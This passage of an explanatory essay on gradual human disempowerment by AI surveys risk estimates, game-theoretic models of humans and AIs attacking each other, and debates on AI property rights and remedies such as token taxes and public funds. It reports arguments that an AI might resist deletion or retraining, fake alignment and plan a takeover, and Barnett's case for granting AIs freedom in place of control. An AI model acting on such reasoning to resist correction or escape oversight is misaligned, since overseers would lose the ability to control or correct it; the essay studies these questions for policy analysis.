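One commenter replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. On this view, the hard part would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on how to stop it, but AI could help with both, and decades of gradual decline would leave plenty of time. The objection is strong while those people still have their power, but by the last stage of Critch's story they have lost it.

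Another commenter doubted that the slow route would ever matter, because technology advanced enough to replace every human industry could also kill everyone quickly. Critch agreed that if humans went extinct by 2035, a sudden loss of control was the more likely cause, and expected the slow route to end in extinction later than that.

### What expert surveys measure

Many surveys of experts combine the machine-owned economy with other outcomes, so they reveal little about how likely experts think it is. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. For a version of the question that specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%.

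Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible but gives permanent disempowerment a 5% chance would give the same answer as someone who thinks the reverse. It is also unclear whether a comfortable life without collective control is "severe" enough to count. A respondent who expected people to lose control but live well on dividends from AI companies might reasonably have answered zero.

The same problem affects some well-known individual estimates. Ord put the chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about one in ten. As Torres notes, extinction is only one type of existential catastrophe, so Ord's figure is not an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

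Experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament, who were asked about extinction alone, put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The 5% in the AI Impacts survey came from different people answering a different question, so the 2-point difference is not an estimate of the chance of disempowerment.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including the concentration of power and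 a combined category of inequality and unemployment.

These numbers can't be compared with Critch's or Ord's, because "catastrophic" means something much milder here. It includes any outcome that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally serious, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

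Five years is also too short for most versions of this scenario. Even if machine-held wealth started at a thousandth of the total and grew by 30 percentage points a year more than human wealth, it would take more than 20 years to reach half. The study is good evidence that many experts worry about concentrated power and lost jobs in the near future, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether people will permanently lose control to machines.

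A survey could separate these outcomes by also asking whether people would still be alive, whether they would live better or worse than today, and whether they could still change the system. Until one does, nobody can say how likely experts think the comfortable outcome is.

### Could peaceful disempowerment be acceptable?

The discussion so far has assumed that losing control of the future would be bad for humanity and therefore bad overall. Definitions of existential risk differ on this. Kasirzadeh defines it in terms of humanity, as most writing on AI risk does, but notes that Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originated on Earth and its potential for "desirable future development". Under Bostrom's definition, people could permanently lose control without a catastrophe if the machines created something valuable enough.

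Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks this might well happen. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people's share of wealth, status and decisions falls, possibly to a very low level, while they keep their rights and benefit from the growth. It would not be peaceful if AI systems stole people's property, made the planet too hot to live on or undermined the law until people had no rights left. Barnett therefore defends only the comfortable version of the scenario. (He also thinks that giving AI systems legal freedom would make them safer, which is a separate argument.)

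Barnett's moral argument begins by comparing AIs to children. Parents accept that their children will grow up, make their own choices and perhaps become more powerful than their parents. Barnett sees no good reason to deny an AI this freedom just because it runs on silicon, if it has the mental capacities that entitle an adult to the same freedom. He also imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and may rewrite the child's mind if the child starts to want anything else, even something as harmless as collecting paperclips. Most people would be horrified, yet Barnett thinks many AI researchers want to treat AI in much the same way.

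The usual reply is that the outcome matters, not whether minds are made of silicon. Human children mostly grow up to care about worthwhile things, whereas an AI might spend the world's resources calculating digits of pi. Barnett thinks advanced AI systems are more likely to have complicated preferences of their own. He also expects many of them to be conscious, because consciousness seems common among animals. This suggests that it is useful and might arise in machines that behave similarly.

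Bostrom described a future in which people gradually hand everything over to AI systems or computer copies of human minds, none of which are conscious. This could happen because computers can't be conscious at all, or because some can but competition favours those that aren't. A system that simply stores its goals might be more efficient than one that has to feel pleasure and pain. The result would be a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, which Bostrom called a "Disneyland without children". An observer might not notice that nobody was conscious, since the machines could still claim to be conscious and enjoying life.

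A machine-owned economy would not be quite as empty as this, because people would still live in part of it. But if machines held 99% of the wealth, the economy's moral value would depend heavily on whether they had experiences. If they did, it might contain far more happiness or far more suffering than today's economy. If they didn't, nearly all of its resources would go to things that mattered to nobody.

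Keeping control of conscious machines may amount to keeping slaves, and handing the future to machines that feel nothing may waste most of it. Both mistakes would be serious, but people who still had control could free the machines later, while people who had given it up might be unable to get it back. Barnett accepts part of this reasoning and favours giving AI freedom gradually, because people know far less about how AI systems will turn out than about how children will.

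Under some moral theories, even a future in which everyone lives very pleasantly would be bad. One example on the EA Forum is a world where everybody permanently lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might call this a dystopia because a civilisation could have created so much more. By that standard, the woman in the town is living through a catastrophe even if she is happy every day, which many people would take as a reason to doubt the standard.

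### The value of self-government

A more common objection to comfortable disempowerment is that people should govern themselves, whether or not this makes them happier. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence enormous even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they had chosen. They compare people in the more extreme version to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor control.

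The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom helps explain why comfort might not be enough. On his account, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time and the slave could not stop him. The woman's monthly payment may be generous and may never stop, but if it depends on firms that voters cannot overrule, she has it only as long as their goals happen to include paying her.

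A sceptic could answer that most people never had much control to lose. One person's vote among millions in a national election almost certainly never decides the result. People would still choose their friends, their religion and how to spend their day, and these choices probably affect their happiness more than economic policy does. People also give up political influence willingly. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who can't vote there, and millions of them moved for better pay.

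The comparison with one voter leaves out what voters can do together. No single vote ended child labour or created public health services, but elections helped to do both, and people who had never voted benefited too. Most foreign workers in the Emirates are also citizens of another country and can usually go home if conditions get bad enough, an option that people in a machine-owned economy would lack.

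## Would property rights for AI systems prevent conflict or speed the loss of control?

An AI system that owns property has something to lose in a war with people, so some writers would give AI systems property rights, more to keep people safe than to be fair to machines. Their opponents expect AI systems with such rights to gain control of the economy, and eventually the government, without a war. Both predictions could come true, because people could avoid a war and still lose control of their future.

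### Why both sides might strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026), makes the most developed case for these rights. It begins with an AI that can plan, has some power to act in the world and has goals that partly conflict with its owner's. Under current law the AI is property, so the company that owns it may delete or retrain it. The company has good reason to do so, because an AI that shares 80% of the company's goals is worth much more to it than one that shares 40%. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. Since the police, and perhaps the army, would side with the company, the AI has reason to disable them too.

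Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AIs. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An attacker would try to disable the other side permanently, because a half-finished attack invites a counterattack. Higher numbers are better for the side that gets them.

| | People attack | People leave the AIs alone |
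|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding off. If people hold off, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever people do, and people face the same payoffs. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have had 3,000 each if both had held off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

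The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order assumes that a successful attacker gains a great deal and that striking is better than waiting. The model also treats eight billion people as one player and all AIs as another, so it leaves out alliances between some people and some AIs.

Threats of punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help. Suppose that when people exploit AIs and the AIs obey, this right gives the AIs 1,500 instead of nothing and people get 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the scheme fails. People would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to keep them obedient, and would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone.

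The AIs might not trust people to honour such a right either. People give something up for as long as they honour it, and if they expect the AIs to get stronger, they have reason to break the promise early.

### How trade could make peace worth more

A contract can benefit both sides. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. If either side refuses to deliver, a court can make it pay. At present an AI cannot make such a deal, since its owner may take whatever it earns.

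A contract in which people and AIs promised not to attack each other would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left, or nobody to sue. Small contracts are enforceable, however, and Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on there being a great many of them. In their model, each side gains 3 from a trade, while a successful attacker gains 5,000. But a side can win a war only once, and it can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

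For contracts to mean anything, AIs would also need the right to own property and to sue those who harm them. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they had. When the Inquisition imprisoned a merchant, his lenders lost their money, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

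An AI with property is also easier to punish, because a court can fine it. Salib and Goldstein would still deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their affairs fully private. Improvement or copying could upset the balance of power very quickly, and privacy could hide this. They take no firm view on whether AIs should vote, but note that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without being able to vote.

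Some evidence suggests that trade makes people less violent towards one another. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. All this evidence also comes from human groups that could not copy themselves or do without human workers.

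### What the peace depends on

Both sides have to expect trade to continue. Suppose they trade once a day, and each trade has a small chance of being the last. For the expected gains to exceed 5,000, that chance must be below 0.06%, or about 20% a year. If it were 0.1%, the expected gains would be only 3,000, however patient both sides were. Salib and Goldstein write that valuing future gains less would in general just require more trades, but if the two sides value them too little, no number of trades is enough. They also accept that the argument fails if the number of trades is fixed in advance. If both sides know that the last trade will be in 2050, each has reason to attack just before it, then to attack earlier still because the other side has the same reason, and so on back to the present.

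Trust matters too, because war is still possible when AIs have rights. An AI that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. If each side chooses once between war and a long peace worth 6,000, peace is the better choice only if the other side is at least 50% likely to choose it too. If peace is worth 10,000, a likelihood of 17% is enough. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, although a richer economy contains more to seize.

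Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to "moderately powerful" AIs because it requires that neither side can win a conflict easily. People can switch off a weaker system such as GPT-4, and a much stronger one might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They think the range in between is wide and could include systems far more capable than any person.

People must also have something that AIs want to buy. At first, people own nearly all the land, energy and computers. Salib and Goldstein accept that selling these would keep the peace only until the AIs had bought them. After that, peace would depend on human labour. Like Smith, they think comparative advantage could keep that labour useful as long as AIs were short of computer chips. If AIs were short of energy instead, they would have reason to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

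Salib and Goldstein's argument is weakest in this scenario, where machines have already bought most of what people owned and people have little work to sell.

### A rule that protects everyone's property

Guive Assadi thinks property rights could protect people even when their labour is worthless. His essay *The case for AI property rights* begins with Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it, and Alaska could not stop them. According to Assadi, the main reason they do not is that owners everywhere would fear losing their property next, and people would stop investing. He cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government took over industry and seized peasants' crops, and the economy collapsed.

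AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone. An AI that helped to rob people would make it easier for other AIs to rob it later. For this to work, the AIs do not have to like people or trade with them, but they do have to need a general rule against theft. Assadi considers three other rules that they might adopt instead:

1. **Only one superintelligence owns anything.** If a single AI could defeat everyone else, it would have nobody to fear. Assadi puts the chance of a rapid, software-driven leap in AI abilities at 5–10%, because progress so far has needed more computing power and data, and neither would grow much during such a leap.
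2. **Only those who are very good at cooperating own anything.** AIs might coordinate so well that they could rob people and still trust one another. Assadi doubts it, since even perfectly rational parties hide information and cannot always bind themselves to keep a promise. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not take his stall.
3. **Only AIs own anything.** Most ways of dividing the world into groups do not lead to war. Assadi thinks this division would become more tempting if people denied AIs rights, because a shared grievance would unite them, as it united rebelling slaves in Rome and Haiti.

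Assadi finds the historical record only partly reassuring. The British did not confiscate all property in India, but the colonists of Tasmania destroyed a society with far less advanced technology, and he considers this the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited those who did it. He concludes that people are safer if many different AIs join the economy gradually than if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly.

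Assadi may underestimate how easily owners can rob one group and reassure the rest. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land. Other landowners kept investing, and many of them bought the land, because they could see that the seizures were aimed at monasteries. AIs might likewise see a seizure of human property as aimed only at humans, and not as a threat to their own property.

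Assadi adds that a right to wages for AIs would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, because a company would recover its training costs only if its AIs wanted to pay it back. But an AI could want to repay the company without wanting people to run the world.

### Freedom instead of tighter control

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett suggests that when AIs ask for independence or show signs of having their own goals, we give them the autonomy they ask for. The long-term aim is to bring them into the legal system, where they would own themselves and could make contracts, much as adult humans do. Many people would instead respond with stricter safety measures. The researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, for example, work on "AI control", which is meant to stop AIs from causing a catastrophe even if their goals are bad.

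Barnett admits that rewarding signs of misalignment with legal rights appears risky. His argument for doing so resembles Salib and Goldstein's: an AI that can pursue its goals legally has less reason to escape or rebel. Control is attractive while people can still enforce it, but giving AIs freedom may be better if they will soon be too strong to control. Barnett's proposal will also seem less dangerous to someone who expects AI abilities to grow gradually and spread among many systems than to someone who expects a few AIs to pull ahead and act together.

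*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that alignment requires legal personhood, because AIs have reason to fake agreement and plan a takeover as long as people force human values on them and forbid them to apply those values to themselves. It concludes that AIs should have the right to modify themselves, including the numerical weights that determine their behaviour. Salib and Goldstein would refuse them almost exactly this right, because it could let them become much more powerful before anyone noticed.

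Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could treat an AI as a person and still require a way to suspend it, as long as the suspension was reversible and the AI's weights and current state were saved. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify legally. Their argument answers a worry they attribute to Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, that rights would make it harder to justify switching off a dangerous system. However, legal permission to suspend an AI does not help a town that cannot run its waterworks without it.

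### The rights monster

In *The Rights Monster*, Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre (2026) oppose property rights for AI systems. They argue that almost any rights for AI, including rights for companies run only by machines, would lead step by step to human disempowerment. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, explains how this might happen:

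1. **An AI runs a company.** Over several centuries, companies have gained many of the rights of people. In the United States, for example, they can spend money to influence elections. An AI that runs a company gets the use of those rights without anyone deciding that it should have them.
2. **AIs ask for more.** People sympathise with AIs more easily than with companies, and an AI can argue its own case to millions of them.
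3. **AIs become full legal persons.** If they could vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters.

Hoel's underlying point is that rights exist to free their holder from control, so giving them to AIs means giving up some control. This is true of a right not to be deleted, but less obviously so of a company's rights. Delaware's draft would let an AI run a company, but the company's human member could dissolve the company at any time. Perhaps the greater danger is that thousands of profitable AI-run companies would lobby to weaken the human members' powers.

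The history of companies supports only part of this argument. Companies have had legal rights for centuries and still cannot vote in national elections, so one right does not automatically lead to the next. But their political rights have grown. In 2010, the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not limit their independent spending on elections. Copied voters also have a partial precedent. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, which let companies that owned property vote, one property manager voted 31 times through different companies.

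One of Hoel's readers replied that companies already had too many rights and asked how to take them back. Another remedy, then, would be to let AI-run companies own property and trade but bar them from spending money on politics. US courts might not allow that restriction.

Hoel and Aguirre also deny that AIs deserve rights for their own sake. They think today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious. Even if these systems were conscious, they argue, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, because an AI may be many copies rather than a single individual who lasts through time, like a person. They recommend building AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that refusing it rights would wrong nobody. They would also require AI systems to be registered, to be controlled by people, and to make decisions that people can read in court.

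### Companies that people own and AIs run

Goldstein and Salib have since helped to design a company whose AI manager does not own it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) begin with an example in which you let an AI assistant improve your home internet. It makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' AIs. Three months later, the FBI tells you that your network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and none of the others admits responsibility. A court cannot punish the AI responsible, or find the person behind it, without knowing which AI it was.

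The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that AIs run and identifiable people own. Its owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs. An action counts as the company's only if it carries the certificate, so the company's actions can always be traced to its owner. In the strictest version, businesses would have to refuse to deal with any AI without a certificate.

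The certificate shows who owns the company, but not what the AIs inside it are trying to do. Arbel and colleagues expect self-interest to keep those AIs' goals consistent. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would waste their money and fail. The survivors would each pursue a consistent set of goals and respond to fines much as ordinary companies do. But the same competition would favour A-corps that kept their profits over those that paid them out, unless the owners insisted on being paid.

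An A-corp's assets are not machine-held wealth, because people are entitled to the profits. But if the owner takes everything, the arrangement gives the AI no reason to keep the peace. Arbel and colleagues recognise this and suggest that owners might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. Suppose an A-corp earns $10 million, its owner takes $9 million and the AI invests the rest for itself. The AI has little reason to rely on that $1 million if the owner can take it back whenever she likes, but if she can't, the money is in effect machine-held wealth.

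One objection is that A-corps would come to control much of the economy. Their designers reply, "Compared to what?" Without A-corps, the profits from automating work may go to the few companies that own the technology. A government could tax A-corps and give the money to people. This tax might do less economic harm than a tax on wages, because an AI may not work less when it keeps less of what it earns. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record, or require companies to train their AIs in different ways so that the AIs did not all end up with the same goals.

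Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make a sudden betrayal less likely. An AI with hidden goals would gather wealth where a court could see and confiscate it. Other A-corps that did well under the law would have reason to help stop a rebel.

The comparison with today's AI companies is fair, and A-corps with many human owners might well be better than a few giant firms. But every listed safeguard against disempowerment depends on voters and governments still being able to act against A-corps, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that ability. The proposal also guarantees human ownership but not the human control that Hoel and Aguirre ask for.

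### Could peace itself concentrate wealth in machines?

If property rights prevent a war, the AIs' wealth can keep compounding. Salib and Goldstein's model includes how much each side gains but not its share of the total. People could gain 3 units from every trade and spend them, while the AIs gained 3 and invested them. There would still be peace, but after enough years the AIs would own nearly everything.

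Taxing AIs could help preserve people's share of wealth, but the AIs might see a heavy tax as the start of an attack. In an earlier example, a tax had to take five-sixths of the machines' income to keep their share of wealth constant. Salib and Goldstein expect governments to avoid extortionate taxes on AIs, as they usually do with foreign companies, because such taxes would destroy the gains from trade. If so, governments would also avoid the taxes that would do most to preserve people's share. Still, AIs whose wealth grew by 2% a year after tax might prefer that to the risks of war. They would probably accept such a tax more readily if it began while they were weak and owned little.

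As machines' share of wealth grows, people rely less on trade for their safety and more on the rule that Assadi describes. Suppose AIs own 20 million and people own 50,000, and trade with people is worth 100 a year to the AIs. At an interest rate of 5%, all future trade is worth 2,000 to them today. Leaving aside the cost of fighting, the AIs would gain far more by taking the 50,000.

But suppose that robbing people made each AI 1% more likely to lose its own property to other AIs. The AIs' combined expected loss would be 200,000, more than they would gain from the robbery, so they would leave people alone. If the added risk were only 0.1%, the expected loss would be 20,000, less than the gain, and they would rob people. The outcome depends on whether the AIs see people's property as a precedent for their own.

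In this example, people are safer when they own less. If they owned 2 million, an added risk of 1% would no longer protect them. So Assadi's rule might keep people alive and fairly comfortable for a very long time, provided they own too little to be worth robbing. That would be better than extinction, but it would also be extreme relative disempowerment.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

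Much of this dispute is about facts that nobody knows yet. Salib and Goldstein's argument assumes that AIs will keep depending on something people can supply, and Assadi's assumes that there will be many AIs that fear one another. Hoel and Aguirre's assumes that each right granted makes the next one harder to refuse. Evidence could eventually help test all three assumptions. For example, a trial of AI-run companies could show whether they lobby for more legal powers, and experiments could test whether AIs become less willing to trust other AIs with their money after watching them rob a human.

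People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether to give AIs property rights. Suppose these rights would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, but raise the chance of a peaceful, permanent loss of control from 20% to 40%. Someone should then favour the rights only if they think the peaceful loss is less than a quarter as bad as extinction. Barnett, who thinks a peaceful loss of control might not be bad at all, would need very little reduction in the risk of war to favour them.

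The moral status of AIs depends on a question of fact, whether a system is conscious, which perhaps nobody can answer, and on a question of values, whether a conscious swarm of copies deserves the rights of a person. Salib and Goldstein avoid both by relying only on how AIs behave, so people who disagree about machine minds can support the same law. But their argument gives people no reason to keep honouring an AI's rights once it is too weak to fight and has nothing left to sell, and it gives AIs no reason to honour the rights of people in the same position.

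## What could keep wealth and decisions in human hands?

The woman in the town has a good income but cannot stop the solar firm. A remedy could double her monthly payment without giving her any more power. The proposals below are in the same order as the chain of claims, from an economy that can run without people to a loss that nobody can undo.

| Remedy | What it tries to prevent | Does it secure income? | Does it secure control? |
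|---|---|---|---|
| Steering technology | An economy that can run without people | Yes, while work lasts | Partly, because workers can strike |
| Compulsory human decisions | Firms and governments handing over their decisions | No | Yes, if people can really refuse |
| A human controller for every company | Machines acquiring assets | No | In law, though perhaps not in practice |
| Taxes on AI | A growing machine share of wealth | Yes | Only through the state |
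| Public funds and citizen shares | A growing machine share of wealth | Yes | Only if people use the votes |
| Subsistence income | People falling below basic needs | Yes | No |
| Land reserved for people | Machines outbidding people for necessities | Yes | Over that land |
| AI delegates | People losing political power | No | Yes, if the delegates are loyal |

### Steering technology

In 2018, Korinek listed three long-run policies for a world in which people and machines compete for scarce land and energy. They are a guaranteed subsistence income, property reserved for people, and "steering progress", which means influencing what kind of technology people develop. For example, a government might fund software that lets a nurse look after more patients rather than fund a robot that replaces her.

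Current taxes, however, encourage firms to replace workers with machines. Payroll taxes apply only to human labour, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, so a firm that automates a job also reduces its tax bill. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and her employer owes another 7.65% in payroll tax, for a total of $64,590. A machine that does the same job for $62,000 costs more than her wage but less than her wage plus the tax. A large enough tax on the machine, or a large enough cut in the payroll tax, would make it cheaper to keep her.

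A tax of that size will not save her job if the machine costs $6,000. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which a robot tax is worthwhile only while the labour market adjusts. Officials would also have to predict how people will use a technology, which is difficult because the software that helps the nurse this year might replace her in three years.

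### Decisions that people have to make

The law could reserve some decisions for people, even when AI would make them faster or better. Kulveit and colleagues suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI autonomy in particular fields. They also suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable, so that people can still navigate the law without AI help.

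European data-protection law already lets people object to some decisions that software makes alone, such as an automatic refusal of a loan. But a bank can avoid the rule by having an employee approve the software's decisions. An employee who reviews 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them.

A rule like this works best for decisions that are rare, important and able to wait. Ministers can take a month to decide whether to sell a reservoir without doing much harm. For ordinary decisions, an inspector could occasionally add a bad recommendation to the queue and see whether anyone rejects it. The employer would also need to pay people who know enough to notice. Kulveit and colleagues propose spending some of the revenue from progressive taxes on AI on keeping people involved in key sectors. That money could pay for the two engineers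 that the water authority lost.

### A human controller for every company

Kulveit and colleagues also mention restrictions on what AI systems may own and which markets they may enter. Banning legal personhood for AI does not impose these restrictions, because an AI can work through a company. A stronger law would require every company to have a human who could dismiss the AI and dissolve the company. To rule out machine-held wealth, the law would also have to entitle some human to the profits.

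British law has a weak version of this rule. Every company must have at least one human director, but that director doesn't have to own anything and may follow the software's advice every time.

The rule would create a problem for charities and foundations, which do useful work without owners. They would need an exemption, perhaps on condition that human trustees could dismiss any AI the organization used. People would then try to pass off ordinary companies as charities.

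A hired front person is the more obvious problem. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year as the registered controller of 10,000 companies has 12 minutes a year for each. The law could limit the number of companies per person, but it could not easily make anyone supervise them closely.

Companies might also register in a country without such a rule. Other countries could then refuse to let a foreign company own land or open a bank account unless it named a human controller. Farmland and power stations cannot move abroad, so the rule would work best for the assets that people most need to keep. It would work worst for digital coins.

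Even a perfectly enforced rule would not fully secure human control, because the person in charge of a waterworks may have the right to dismiss the AI that runs it but no one who can do the AI's work.

### How a token tax would work

A levy on machine-held wealth could keep machines' share of wealth constant, but it might have to take most of their income. Most current proposals tax something else. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from water fees for data centres to public ownership. American lawmakers have proposed several of them, including taxes on AI tokens and on data centres' energy use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). One bill would tax tokens and spend the money on jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

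*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) has the most detailed design. It proposes a percentage tax on the price of the tokens a customer uses, which the country where the customer lives would collect. Suppose a woman in Athens asks an American company's AI for legal advice, and the tokens cost $100 over a year. At a rate of 10%, the company would owe Greece $10. Moving its computers to a tax haven wouldn't reduce the tax, because the customer would still be in Athens. The company would probably add some or all of the $10 to her bill.

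Irwin and colleagues exempt business use from the tax on tokens so that the tax does not discourage investment. A hotel company in Athens that spent $100,000 on tokens to manage its bookings, for example, would pay no tax on them.

This exemption makes sense while people are the main customers, but it leaves out the economy that Critch and Alexander describe, since automated firms that traded only with one another would pay no tax. If people spend $10 billion a year on tokens and companies spend $90 billion, the tax raises $1 billion, or 1% of all spending on tokens. If companies' spending then grows to $990 billion while people's stays the same, the tax still raises $1 billion, which is 0.1% of the new total.

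Irwin and colleagues accept this limit and design the tax only for the period when people are still the main consumers. Once AI both produces and consumes, a government would have to decide how much of the AI capital itself to take. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* similarly predicts that consumption taxes will work well during the transition but may fail once AI can do everything.

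Collecting the tax would be difficult too, because AI companies could report fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks, each for use if the one before it fails:

1. The cloud company that runs the model counts the tokens independently.
2. The tax office charges a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil.
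3. Outside auditors inspect the model's inner workings.

The first two checks do not work reliably yet, so for now a government would need full inspections, which companies would resist to protect their secrets. Where one company owns both the cloud and the model, it would be auditing itself under the first check. A firm could also avoid buying tokens by running a free model on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such firms.

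Even defining what to tax is hard. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund", funded by technology taxes, to help with job losses (Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). The tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) points out that Kelly's bill taxes "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data. A 3-megabyte holiday photo would count as 300 units, while a short contract that once took a lawyer all afternoon might count as one.

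If AI makes the economy much larger, governments may not need new taxes, because growth could raise revenue without any increase in rates, as *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues. Whether it does depends on what they tax. If an economy doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 54% to 20%, total wages fall from 54 to 40, so a government that relied on taxing wages would collect less at the same rates.

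### Public funds and Alaska's dividend

Besides taxing income from AI each year, a government could own part of the companies through a public fund. Under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, the largest AI companies would pay a single tax of half their shares, which would go into a new sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The public would then receive half of any dividends, and could have about half the votes if the shares carried votes and the fund used them.

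A fund can also spend a smaller share of its wealth each year than households do. In an earlier example, people spent 4% of their wealth each year, and machines took 173 years to go from owning 0.1% of the world's wealth to owning half. If a fund held all of people's wealth and paid out only 1% a year, machines would take about 690 years. But people without wages would have a strong reason to vote for larger payouts. The fund also could not buy ownerless firms' shares, since these firms have none.

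Alaska has used oil money to run such a fund since 1976, when voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund now holds $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). That is about $124,000 for each resident. Since 1982, the state has paid most residents an equal yearly dividend, which has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022 (Alaska Department of Revenue, *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*).

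Alaska used to set its dividend with a formula based on the fund's earnings. In 2016, the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker cut that to $696 million, according to the court opinion on FindLaw. The dividend per person fell to $1,022, from $2,072 the year before. One serving and two former legislators sued, but the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend is ordinary spending, which the legislature must approve each year and the governor may veto (Justia's *Wielechowski v. Alaska*).

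Politicians have set the amount ever since. In 2018, they also began using the fund's earnings to balance the state budget, as Bohrer (2025) reports in *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*. Residents received $1,000 each in 2025, when the old formula would have given them about $3,800. In 2026, they received $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, compared with roughly $3,900 under the formula, according to Keithley (2026) in *The Friday column*.

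The fund now provides about two-thirds of the revenue the state can spend freely, and legislators argued in 2025 that limiting the dividend to $1,000 let them spend more on schools. Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, replies that cutting the dividend hurts most families more than other ways of raising money would. A $2,700 loss is 9% of a $30,000 income but less than 1% of a $300,000 income.

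Alaska's fund is an encouraging example of public ownership. It has survived for decades and grown, partly because the state constitution protects its principal. The constitution did not protect the dividend, and elected politicians halved it in a single year, even though nearly every voter received it. Most Alaskans had other income, and they could still vote those politicians out. People who lived on their dividend would be in a much weaker position.

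A constitution could protect the payout as well, or the state could give each citizen shares in their own name. But people can sell their shares. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher in the early 1990s, and many sold theirs cheaply to buyers who ended up with large stakes in industry. The state would therefore probably have to ban citizens from selling their shares, and find a practical way for millions of owners to vote.

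### A subsistence income and land reserved for people

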